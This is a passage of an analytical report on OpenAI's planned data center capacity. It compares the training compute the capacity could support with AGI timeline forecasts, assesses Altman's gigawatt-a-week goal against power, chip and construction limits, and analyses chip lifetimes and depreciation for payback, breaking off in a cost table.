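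With newer chips and 30 gigawatts of total power, the share makes this much difference:

- At 80%, the run reaches 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- At one-third, it reaches 6 × 10²⁸.
- If half the compute goes to research and a quarter of that half to the largest run (an invented split), it reaches 2.3 × 10²⁸.

No single campus will have 30 gigawatts, so the largest runs would also need to be split across several sites. The usual method gives each site a full copy of the model and part of each batch of training data. Each site computes how its data would change the model, the sites exchange results, and they all make the same update before starting the next batch.

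Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would require each update to take less than 4.8 seconds. Exchanging results between sites would add about a quarter of a second per update, or at most five days over the whole run. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

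Applied to OpenAI's sites, with 35% utilization for 100 days, the formula gives:

| Sites joined in one run | H100-equivalents | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Abilene and Shackelford | 4.7 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Those two with New Mexico, Milam, Michigan and Wisconsin | 16 million | 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All six and Pike County | 37 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

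OpenAI couldn't do the last of these until the Pike County site is complete, which it expects in 2032. Epoch AI thinks companies would rather use one large campus when they can, because long links add points of failure and engineering work. But if Epoch AI's cost estimates are roughly right, distance is a smaller obstacle to a giant training run than the revenue OpenAI would lose by taking so many computers away from customers.

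### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute transformative AI requires. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra used biology to estimate how much training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, then estimated when someone could afford it.

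The lowest of these "biological anchors" is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put some weight on these two anchors and on several between them, and assumed that algorithms would improve and computing would get cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, with a central date around 2050.

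To compare OpenAI's plan with these numbers, we have to convert it to 2020 algorithms. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 each year. If that continued from 2020 to 2030, algorithms would become roughly 10,000 to 30,000 times more efficient. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would then be equivalent to about 2–5 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is billions of times more than the lowest anchor and tens of millions of times less than the highest.

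The planned gigawatts fall near the middle of Cotra's range, but the range spans 17 orders of magnitude, so almost any large data center program of this decade would fall inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection, that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI software that their totals can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. GPT-4 offers some support for his view, since it used 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor without transforming the economy.

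Cotra's assumptions about money look better. Cotra supposed that spending on one training run might eventually reach 1% of the largest country's GDP, or more than $300 billion today. If 30 gigawatts cost $1.4 trillion and last five years, using all of it for 100 days costs about $77 billion. That is well within Cotra's limit, though it would have seemed an extraordinary amount for one model in 2020. Cotra's expectations have also changed a great deal. Cotra made the 2026 extrapolation from Anthropic's faster research, which put superintelligence in late 2027.

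### Epoch AI's estimates for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run would be possible by 2030, a narrower question than Cotra's. Of the four limits it considered (electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the time signals take to move through a huge model), electricity was the tightest. The study concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, an increase over GPT-4 about as large as GPT-4's over GPT-2. It did not estimate whether such a model would be AGI.

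Epoch expected a 5-gigawatt campus to support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the first table's figure for 5 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. Most of the gap arises because Epoch assumed the run would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the count, and last over 300 days, which triples it. Better chips account for the rest. With the chips projected for Shackelford, 5 IT gigawatts running for 300 days in 8-bit would reach 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

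Epoch AI has since lowered its figure slightly. Its *What will AI look like in 2030?* expects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. The bigger change since 2024 is that these sizes look more ordinary. The 2024 study treated a 5-gigawatt campus as a rumor about OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI has now leased one with 8 gigawatts of IT capacity.

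These are extrapolations of what the industry was already doing, so if OpenAI's plan matches them, the company is keeping up with the trend.

### AI 2027 and the newest forecasts

Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027 and produces superintelligence by the end of that year. In the scenario, the leading company has about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in December 2027, equivalent to 15 million H100s. Its main model takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and two further rounds of training add 10²⁸ each. The total of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP is less than a quarter of what 30 gigawatts of newer chips could do in 100 days.

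This estimate matches OpenAI's plans most closely. OpenAI's forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 is about what Dean estimated for the leading company. But Dean assumed that company would be OpenAI and started from OpenAI's spending and growth. The match therefore shows that OpenAI's plans have stayed close to an extrapolation of its past, but it does not show that its leaders believe the rest of the scenario. Dean also calls the breakdown of the company's compute use a best guess, not an informed forecast.

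The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, no longer starts from a fixed amount of training compute. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate the requirement from trends in revenue, in the length of tasks that models can complete, and in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineering. They still use "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, but call the idea that a single training compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught".

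The simplest version of their method needs no gigawatts at all. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of spring 2028, close to OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, although automating coding is an easier milestone than automating research. The starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound, which would add almost two years if the doubling time stayed the same.

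These forecasts have changed much faster than OpenAI's building plans. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The summer update moved them slightly earlier again. It also specified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, which the group's earlier forecasts had not made clear.

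METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the same kind of model and gives a somewhat later date for a harder milestone. It assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

| Estimate | What it estimates | Compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms | 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% chance by 2031 |
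| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest feasible training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Training run if trends continue | About 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 |
| Dean, 2025 | Training in a scenario that ends in superintelligence | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automation of coding | No fixed figure | Medians from about 2028 to 2030 |
| METR, 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | No fixed figure | About 2032 |

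The compute figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Cotra's is an estimate of the compute that transformative AI would require, Epoch AI's is a limit on supply, and Dean's is part of a scenario in which AI researchers make training far more efficient within months. Comparing OpenAI's planned 30 gigawatts with Epoch's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore can't show that OpenAI is building enough for AGI, because Epoch's figure is not an estimate of what AGI requires.

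### Why training FLOP is a poor measure of what a data center can do

Better algorithms reduce the power needed to train any given model. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, one gigawatt in 2030 would be equivalent to about 40 to 60 gigawatts of the same chips in 2026. Over longer periods, uncertainty about algorithmic progress outweighs all other uncertainties. METR's model projects that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient by 2035, so two people who agreed on the number of gigawatts could still disagree by a factor of 100,000 about what they could train.

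Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, also changes the calculation. Much of the compute is used to run the model on these attempts, which is closer to inference than to traditional training. Dean expected this and other late-stage training to grow from 40% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 95% by the end of 2027. The attempts can run in different places, so the limit on joining distant sites matters less. FLOP is also a worse guide to how well chips do this work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total computing speed grew 2.6 times.

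Compute for experiments may matter more than the size of the largest run. In Dean's scenario, the leading company uses only 20% of its compute for training at the end of 2027, compared with 35% for experiments and 22% for generating training data. It uses 6%, or about a million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. Abilene alone will have that much compute when all eight buildings are open. If Dean is right, OpenAI could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at a site it has nearly finished, provided it had a model good enough to do the work.

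Those researchers would then compete for computers to test their ideas. Dean's 35% comes to about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 2 IT gigawatts of the chips projected for Shackelford. Someone who expects automated research therefore has a reason to want many gigawatts, even without planning a giant training run. So we can't rule out that OpenAI is planning for automated research by showing that it splits its computers among many sites and uses.

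### The argument that AI progress will slow after 2028–2030

Some forecasters think the years of the buildout are unusually important because compute can't keep growing this fast for long. They argue that if AGI doesn't arrive by around 2030, progress will slow and AGI could be much further away.

Money is the main constraint on compute growth. Epoch AI expects the industry's spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but that share can't exceed 100%. If they started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, which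 Epoch considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. It also projects that natural text will run out around 2029.

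A simple calculation shows how this could concentrate the chance of AGI in the years when compute grows fastest. Suppose AGI requires up to a million times more effective compute than is available now, with the threshold equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. The chance of reaching it in a given year is then log₁₀(yearly growth) ÷ 6. Both this range and the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms are invented. The slower growth rate, 1.4 times a year, is Dean's estimate of the yearly increase in how much computing a dollar buys, so it assumes that spending has stopped growing.

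| | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms don't improve | 10% a year | 2.4% a year |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year throughout | 18% a year | 10% a year |
| Algorithms slow down along with compute | 18% a year | 4.4% a year |

If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, the slowdown in compute growth cuts the yearly chance by less than half. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, the chance falls by about three-quarters. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without a growing supply of computers to test them on.

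*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes that the length of tasks AI can complete and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at steady rates. In its model, better algorithms come from spending more on compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in task length. A commenter in the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* attributes over 90% of algorithmic progress to larger scale. But compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period, so it is hard to infer from the past what would happen to one without the other. Their past relationship could also stop holding if AI systems that do research supply far more labor for each experiment.

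Epoch AI expects a slowdown but sees no reason for progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add better chips every year, and researchers could keep training new models. The slowdown also might not happen if AI earns enough to pay for further growth. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that all the main trends can continue until 2030, and that a change in investors' mood is one of the most credible reasons they might not.

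*Slowdown After 2028* also relied on signs that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. That part has held up poorly, since OpenAI's newest models have produced results on open mathematics problems. The economic part is unresolved. Epoch AI's latest figures show the computing power of new AI chips growing about 2.5 times a year, well below the surge of 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing about 3 times a year. This fits the early stage of the argument, in which the leading companies grow faster than the industry, but it doesn't show whether they will reach a limit on that growth.

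People with much longer timelines also expect compute growth to slow, but they don't think AGI is likely before then. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to the level that automating remote work might require. Steady percentage growth would reach that level in seven to eight years, but the author expects growth to slow as revenue rises, which makes the date much later. On this view, AGI is more likely during the buildout years than in the years just after them, but most of the total probability still falls after the buildout. The AI Futures Project similarly finds that slower growth in compute and labor stretches out the late part of its forecasts.

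An OpenAI leader who accepted the argument would want as much compute as possible before 2030, and so would have a reason to make the commitments. But if the argument is right, the buildout makes AGI by 2030 more likely whatever OpenAI's leaders believe. A company that bought 30 gigawatts of computing capacity to sell chatbots would raise the chance just as much, provided it used the computers for the same research.

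### What a match in size can show about intent

The same 30 gigawatts can match very different estimates, depending on how the chips are used. A training run on an eighth of the newer chips would total 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the main model in Dean's scenario. Using all of them for 300 days at 8-bit precision would bring the total to about 10³⁰ FLOP, five times Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030. OpenAI's contracts are compatible with both assumptions, so an observer who wants a match can nearly always find one.

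Given OpenAI's past growth, a number this large is also expected. Its power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and would have to grow only about 1.7 times a year to go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030. The plan would look the same whether OpenAI's leaders chose 30 gigawatts because they knew AGI needed that much or because they expected demand to keep growing, but more slowly than before. The plan's size alone therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

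A plan too small for these forecasts would have been stronger evidence about timelines than the actual plan is. If OpenAI had planned only 1 gigawatt for 2030, its largest possible training run would have been under 10²⁸ FLOP, smaller than the main run in the most aggressive of these forecasts. Its talk of building superintelligence would then have been hard to believe without a great leap in algorithms. The actual plan removes that objection, since it is large enough for a company that means to build AGI this decade, but it would also suit a company that means to serve a few billion users.

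Evidence of how OpenAI will use the computers would be more useful than a count of them. For example, an internal schedule that reserved most of the Pike County site for one model would fit a belief by OpenAI in a decisive training run much better than a plan to serve customers. High-capacity links between the sites would be weaker evidence, because they cost so little compared with the data centers that a company might add them just to keep the option of such a run open.

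## Altman's gigawatt-a-week goal and the time it implies

OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, which is modest compared with a goal Altman set in September 2025. In his short essay *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". The "factory" is a metaphor for an entire supply chain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025) describes the factory as a "technical and financial apparatus" for adding capacity.

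Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer, or it might tutor every student on earth. He justified the goal by arguing that with too little computing, people would have to choose between the two. At a gigawatt a week, 10 gigawatts would take ten weeks to build.

### A goal without a deadline

Altman attached no date to the goal. He wrote only that "it will take us years to get to this milestone" and that it would need innovation in everything from chips and power to construction and robotics. He came closest to a deadline in a note to staff that same week, where he aimed for 250 gigawatts by 2033.

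He was more cautious on the October 28 livestream, where he gave the $1.4 trillion total. "We're not committed to this yet," he said of the gigawatt-a-week goal, according to Briefly. He hoped to cut the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, citing Reuters, notes that he did not explain how capital costs would halve.

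OpenAI has kept the goal in 2026 but still hasn't set a date for it. The show notes for Altman's July 28 interview on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best mention "the plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week". By October he was talking about how robots might do the building. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports Altman's view that "self-replicating" data centers, where AI-controlled robots would run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build more data centers, are "within grasp".

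### What 52 gigawatts a year would cost

At Altman's target price, the yearly cost would be:

52 × $20 billion = $1.04 trillion

Prices in 2025 were much higher. Newsio (2025) valued the 17 gigawatts OpenAI had announced by late September at about $850 billion, or $50 billion each:

52 × $50 billion = $2.6 trillion

The first sum is about what Epoch AI expects the whole industry to spend on AI chips and data centers in 2026. The second would be around 8% of US GDP and exceeds a very bullish forecast for worldwide AI capital spending. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects that spending to total about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. That averages $1.8 trillion a year.

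To reach the target price, chips would have to become much cheaper per watt. Diamandis (2026), in *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, also puts a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion and attributes $35 billion of that to chips. Even if the land, the building and the power equipment were free, a gigawatt would still cost $15 billion more than Altman's target. OpenAI's own Jalapeno chip could help by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, but OpenAI still has to buy memory and manufacturing from others.

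Altman's $1.4 trillion total works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, which seems to include five years of running costs. If the $20 billion target also has to cover those costs, it requires a 57% cut.

### Electricity, chips and builders

The United States uses roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Fifty-two gigawatts of data centers running around the clock would use about 455, so each year of building would add 11% of current national demand. After five years, the new data centers would need more than half as much electricity as the country uses now.

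China shows that an economy can add power this quickly without robots. OpenAI's infrastructure blueprint (2025) notes that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than 8 gigawatts a week. Most of that was solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum. If the new plants ran at a fifth of capacity (a rough assumption), they would supply about 86 gigawatts on average, still well above the 52 that Altman's goal requires. But China built them for its entire economy, while OpenAI would need the 52 gigawatts for itself.

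The United States is a long way from that pace. Diamandis reports, from a conversation with the energy forecaster Ramez Naam, that a new request to connect to the Texas grid will wait until 2032 and that gas turbine makers have sold out their production for the next seven years. A developer who ordered a turbine in August 2026 would therefore receive it in about 2033. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it where they need it. Solar panels with batteries, which Naam considers the fastest source of new power, would avoid the wait for turbines.

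Chip supply is harder to measure in gigawatts, but the two largest AI developers give a rough idea. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to pass 5 gigawatts each by the end of 2026 and to take about 30% of the capacity added worldwide this year. By OpenAI's estimates they had 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025, so they would add at least 6.7:

6.7 GW ÷ 0.30 ≈ 22 GW added worldwide in 2026

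OpenAI's goal is more than twice that. If the company took a third of all new capacity, the world would have to add 156 gigawatts a year, seven times as much as now. For comparison, Gillett cites a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute that the world's AI computing would reach 100 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate.

Altman has complained that suppliers are not expanding fast enough. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," he said in October 2026, when asked why high prices had not brought more memory and chips. He explained that memory makers are careful because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Supplying a gigawatt a week would require them to build for several times today's demand and to trust that it would last.

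Construction would have to grow even more. A gigawatt campus usually takes two to two and a half years to build, so to finish one every week, OpenAI and its partners would need 104 to 130 under construction at once. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman describes gigawatt campuses with 10,000 skilled tradespeople on site. If every site were fully staffed, that would be 1.0–1.3 million workers, equal to around one in seven people in the US construction industry. The real number would be lower, because sites need fewer people at the beginning and end of construction.

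Even Abilene, OpenAI's fastest large project, falls far short of a gigawatt a week. Seven buildings with 0.72 gigawatts of IT capacity opened there in the roughly 14 months after the first one, if Epoch AI's estimate for the last two is right. That is about 12 megawatts a week, so OpenAI would need more than 80 sites adding capacity at that pace. It would also need more than two contracts a week as large as the 457-megawatt TensorWave deal that Dina reported.

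### How many years of growth the goal requires

OpenAI probably added about 4 gigawatts in 2026, or one every 13 weeks. The low estimate of its capacity implies only 1.6. If yearly additions grow by a constant factor *g*, the time needed to reach 52 is:

years = log(52 ÷ additions in 2026) ÷ log(*g*)

Counting from the middle of 2026 gives these dates:

| Growth in yearly additions | Starting from 4 GW | Starting from 1.6 GW |
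|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 6.3 years (late 2032) | 8.6 years (early 2035) |
| 2 times a year | 3.7 years (early 2030) | 5.0 years (mid-2031) |
| 3 times a year | 2.3 years (late 2028) | 3.2 years (late 2029) |

If the 4-gigawatt figure is right, OpenAI's additions roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, and the bottom row assumes that growth rate continues. But after two more years of tripling, OpenAI would add 36 gigawatts in 2028, far more than the whole world added in 2026. Many of the power plants and buildings needed for that would have to be under construction already, and the sites with public schedules add up to far less than 36 gigawatts.

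Dylan Patel forecasts something close to a gigawatt a week. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 50 gigawatts each by 2028, because they earn more from each chip than other buyers and can outbid them. Going from 5 gigawatts to 50 in two years at a constant growth rate would mean adding about 34 in the second year, or two-thirds of a gigawatt a week. His forecast is an outlier, since OpenAI itself plans to have only 30 gigawatts by 2030.

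OpenAI's plan for 2030 implies much slower growth than the table assumes. If the company ends 2026 with 5.9 gigawatts and 2030 with 30, its yearly additions need to grow only about 17% a year, and in 2030 it would add 7.5 gigawatts, or one every seven weeks. Starting from the low estimate, it would have to add about 12 gigawatts in 2030, or one every four weeks. In both cases, OpenAI would still be adding less than a gigawatt a week when the plan ends. If additions then doubled every year, it would reach that rate in 2032 or 2033.

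Altman's 250 gigawatts imply the same period. To go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 250 at the end of 2033, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 1.84 every year. On that path OpenAI would add 34 gigawatts in 2031 and 62 in 2032, passing one a week in 2032. The 30-gigawatt plan would leave OpenAI behind that path, and it would then need to add another 220 gigawatts in the three years to the end of 2033, an average of 1.4 a week.

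So OpenAI would most plausibly reach the goal in the early 2030s. It could do so in the late 2020s only if growth continues at a rate that its plan does not assume.

### Whether the goal depends on robots

The goal may mean that Altman expects AI to do much of the work. He listed robotics among the necessary innovations from the start, and in July 2026 he said that OpenAI would "eventually", or perhaps soon, have to make robots to automate the supply chain, including power and chip production, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In the same interview he called AGI "very close" and predicted that robotics would have a breakthrough comparable to the launch of ChatGPT within two to three years. An economy in which robots build chip factories, power plants and data centers would probably meet the definition of transformative AI.

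Such a breakthrough would come between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Altman described it as the moment when ordinary people can give a robot an instruction and watch it do the task, which is much less than having thousands of robots wire a power plant. Someone would still have to manufacture and deploy the robots, so a weekly gigawatt built mainly by robots would also be unlikely before the early 2030s.

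Robots would not remove every obstacle. John Collison, the Stripe co-founder who hosted the October podcast, asked Altman whether permits and parts were holding up data centers more than labor was. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this was how the shortage would end "over a long period of time" (Constantin). His answer addresses the parts but not the permits. A robot can't shorten an environmental review or a hearing before state regulators, and a company trying to start a new gigawatt campus every week would face many of both.

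The other reading is that Altman has in mind years of ordinary industrial growth, with more factories, more power plants and more trained electricians. His essay fits this reading too, because it compares the United States unfavorably with countries that build chip factories and new energy production "much faster", and those countries do so with human workers. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* records that in October 2025 he considered energy the binding constraint on making more chips, which is a problem with a conventional remedy.

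The second reading explains the quantity better. China's experience suggests that a large industrial effort could supply the electricity for a gigawatt a week, and reaching that pace by 2033 would require slower growth than OpenAI's recent rate. The first reading explains the price better. More factories and workers would not obviously cut the cost of a gigawatt by more than half, and could easily raise it in a shortage. Altman has described robots mainly as a way to make "a lot of really cheap compute". He may therefore expect people to build most of the early capacity, and AI to make later capacity cheap enough for the buildout to continue.

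If so, the gigawatt-a-week pace would come after very capable AI, and the new capacity would mainly serve to run such systems widely rather than to build the first one.

Altman risked almost nothing by announcing the goal, so it is weaker evidence about timelines than any of OpenAI's signed contracts. A leader who expected AGI soon would be more likely to talk about self-replicating data centers than one who expected only better chatbots, so the announcement is probably some evidence that Altman expects AGI soon. But a leader who was raising money from investors and seeking faster permits from governments would also have a reason to describe very large plans.

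Even if people rather than robots build the data centers, taking the goal seriously requires believing that AI will earn enough to pay them. At the target price, OpenAI and its partners would still have to spend over $1 trillion a year, almost four times the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030. Altman seems to expect revenue on that scale, since he spoke in July of earning modest profits on "trillions" of dollars of revenue.

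## Calculating the payback period from chip lifetimes

The owner of a data center has to recover the cost of its chips within a few years, before they lose most of their value, and OpenAI has to sell enough in those years to pay the rent. Chip lifetimes therefore set a deadline for the revenue Altman expects. If only AGI could bring in that revenue, OpenAI's leaders would have to expect AGI before the deadline, but the contracts are much weaker evidence about AGI if ordinary sales growth could do it.

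### Physical, economic and accounting life

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when the owner would earn more by switching it off or replacing it. Its accounting life, also called its depreciation life, is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts.

Physical life is usually the longest of a chip's lifetimes. Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and Microsoft had retired its V100s after eight years. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that these chips still worked. In one US supercomputing cluster, staff replaced only 0.36% of A100 chips a year and 0.82% of H100s, although the H100 record covers just 146 days. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interruptions to a training run at Meta, most of which didn't require a new chip.

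Managers choose a chip's accounting life, the number of years over which they spread its price as an expense. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit in the early years but doesn't change the price the owner paid or the rent the owner collects.

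| Company | Accounting life of servers | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Six years | Covers most of its servers and networking equipment |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Figure from its credit agreements, which assume no resale value |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised the life from four years to six in July 2022 |
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut the life of some equipment from six years to five in January 2025 |
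| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised the life from five years in January 2025 |

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta (2025) expected its change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the gain in profit at $1.00 a share. Both estimates could be right, since the companies use their servers differently, but the contrast shows how much judgment goes into them.

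*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders negotiated its six-year figure. This may make the figure more informative, because lenders would lose money if the chips became worthless too soon, although rent from signed contracts may protect them.

### Michael Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, argues that technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*) and estimated that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. His main reason is that Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of the old ones.

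Depreciating the $35 billion of chips in a one-gigawatt data center over three years instead of six raises the yearly expense from $5.8 billion to $11.7 billion. Oracle had about $60 billion of computers and other machinery in service in May 2026, so halving the depreciation period for all of it would add roughly $10 billion to its yearly expenses.

Microsoft's Nadella replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia's Kress had told investors in August that customers were fully using Nvidia chips in every cloud the company serves. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since Microsoft owns many chips and Nvidia sells them. But Rajgopal argues that a chip can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment earns too little. Under US accounting rules, a company can also keep chips on its books above their market price, as long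 as it expects them to bring in at least their remaining book value in total cash.

Burry could also be partly right even if chips last six years. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early, which the cloud companies' accounts don't reflect. Suppose the rent on a chip falls by 20% a year for six years. The owner would collect 66% of the total rent in the first three years but charge only half the chip's cost against it. Reported profit would be too high early on and too low later, even though the six-year estimate was correct.

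### Rental and resale prices in 2026

Burry's critics have found support in the rental market. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, up 22% in a month. The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, the founder of the price-data company Silicon Data, also said rents for some older chips had risen.

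H100s were expensive to rent for the work they do. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply that each chip there does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If that ratio holds for the B200, it rented for about $2.70 per H100-equivalent, less than an actual H100. Customers probably paid extra for H100s because they couldn't get enough newer chips, so H100 rents could fall quickly once supply improves.

The rental data are also inconsistent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October index of transactions with a median advertised price of $3.53, based on only 36 listings. The $3.28 figure comes from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, so the difference between September and October may partly reflect different methods.

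Older chips could stay in demand even after the shortage. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the cheapest suitable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Companies can run such models on older hardware. Ornn has a commercial interest in an active market for old chips, but the argument is plausible because many tasks don't need the newest model.

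Resale prices would be a more direct test, but the market is young. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s only in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Many owners also can't sell freely. Cape Fear Advisors found that credit agreements bar CoreWeave and two other cloud companies from routinely selling the servers those agreements financed. For these companies, an old chip's value depends on the rent they can get after its first contract ends.

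### The owner's case for one gigawatt

Suppose a single owner spends $35 billion on chips and $15 billion on land, buildings and power equipment for one gigawatt, all at 8% interest. Equal yearly payments that repay a cost over *n* years at interest rate *r* are:

yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

If the owner repays the chips over five years and the rest, or "plant", over twenty:

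$35 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ≈ $8.8 billion for the chips

$15 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ $1.5 billion for the plant

The total is about $10.3 billion a year. Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, which gives these results before power and staff:

| Chip life | Yearly cost of chips | Yearly cost of plant | Total | Left from $13.3 billion of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
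| 3 years | $13.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
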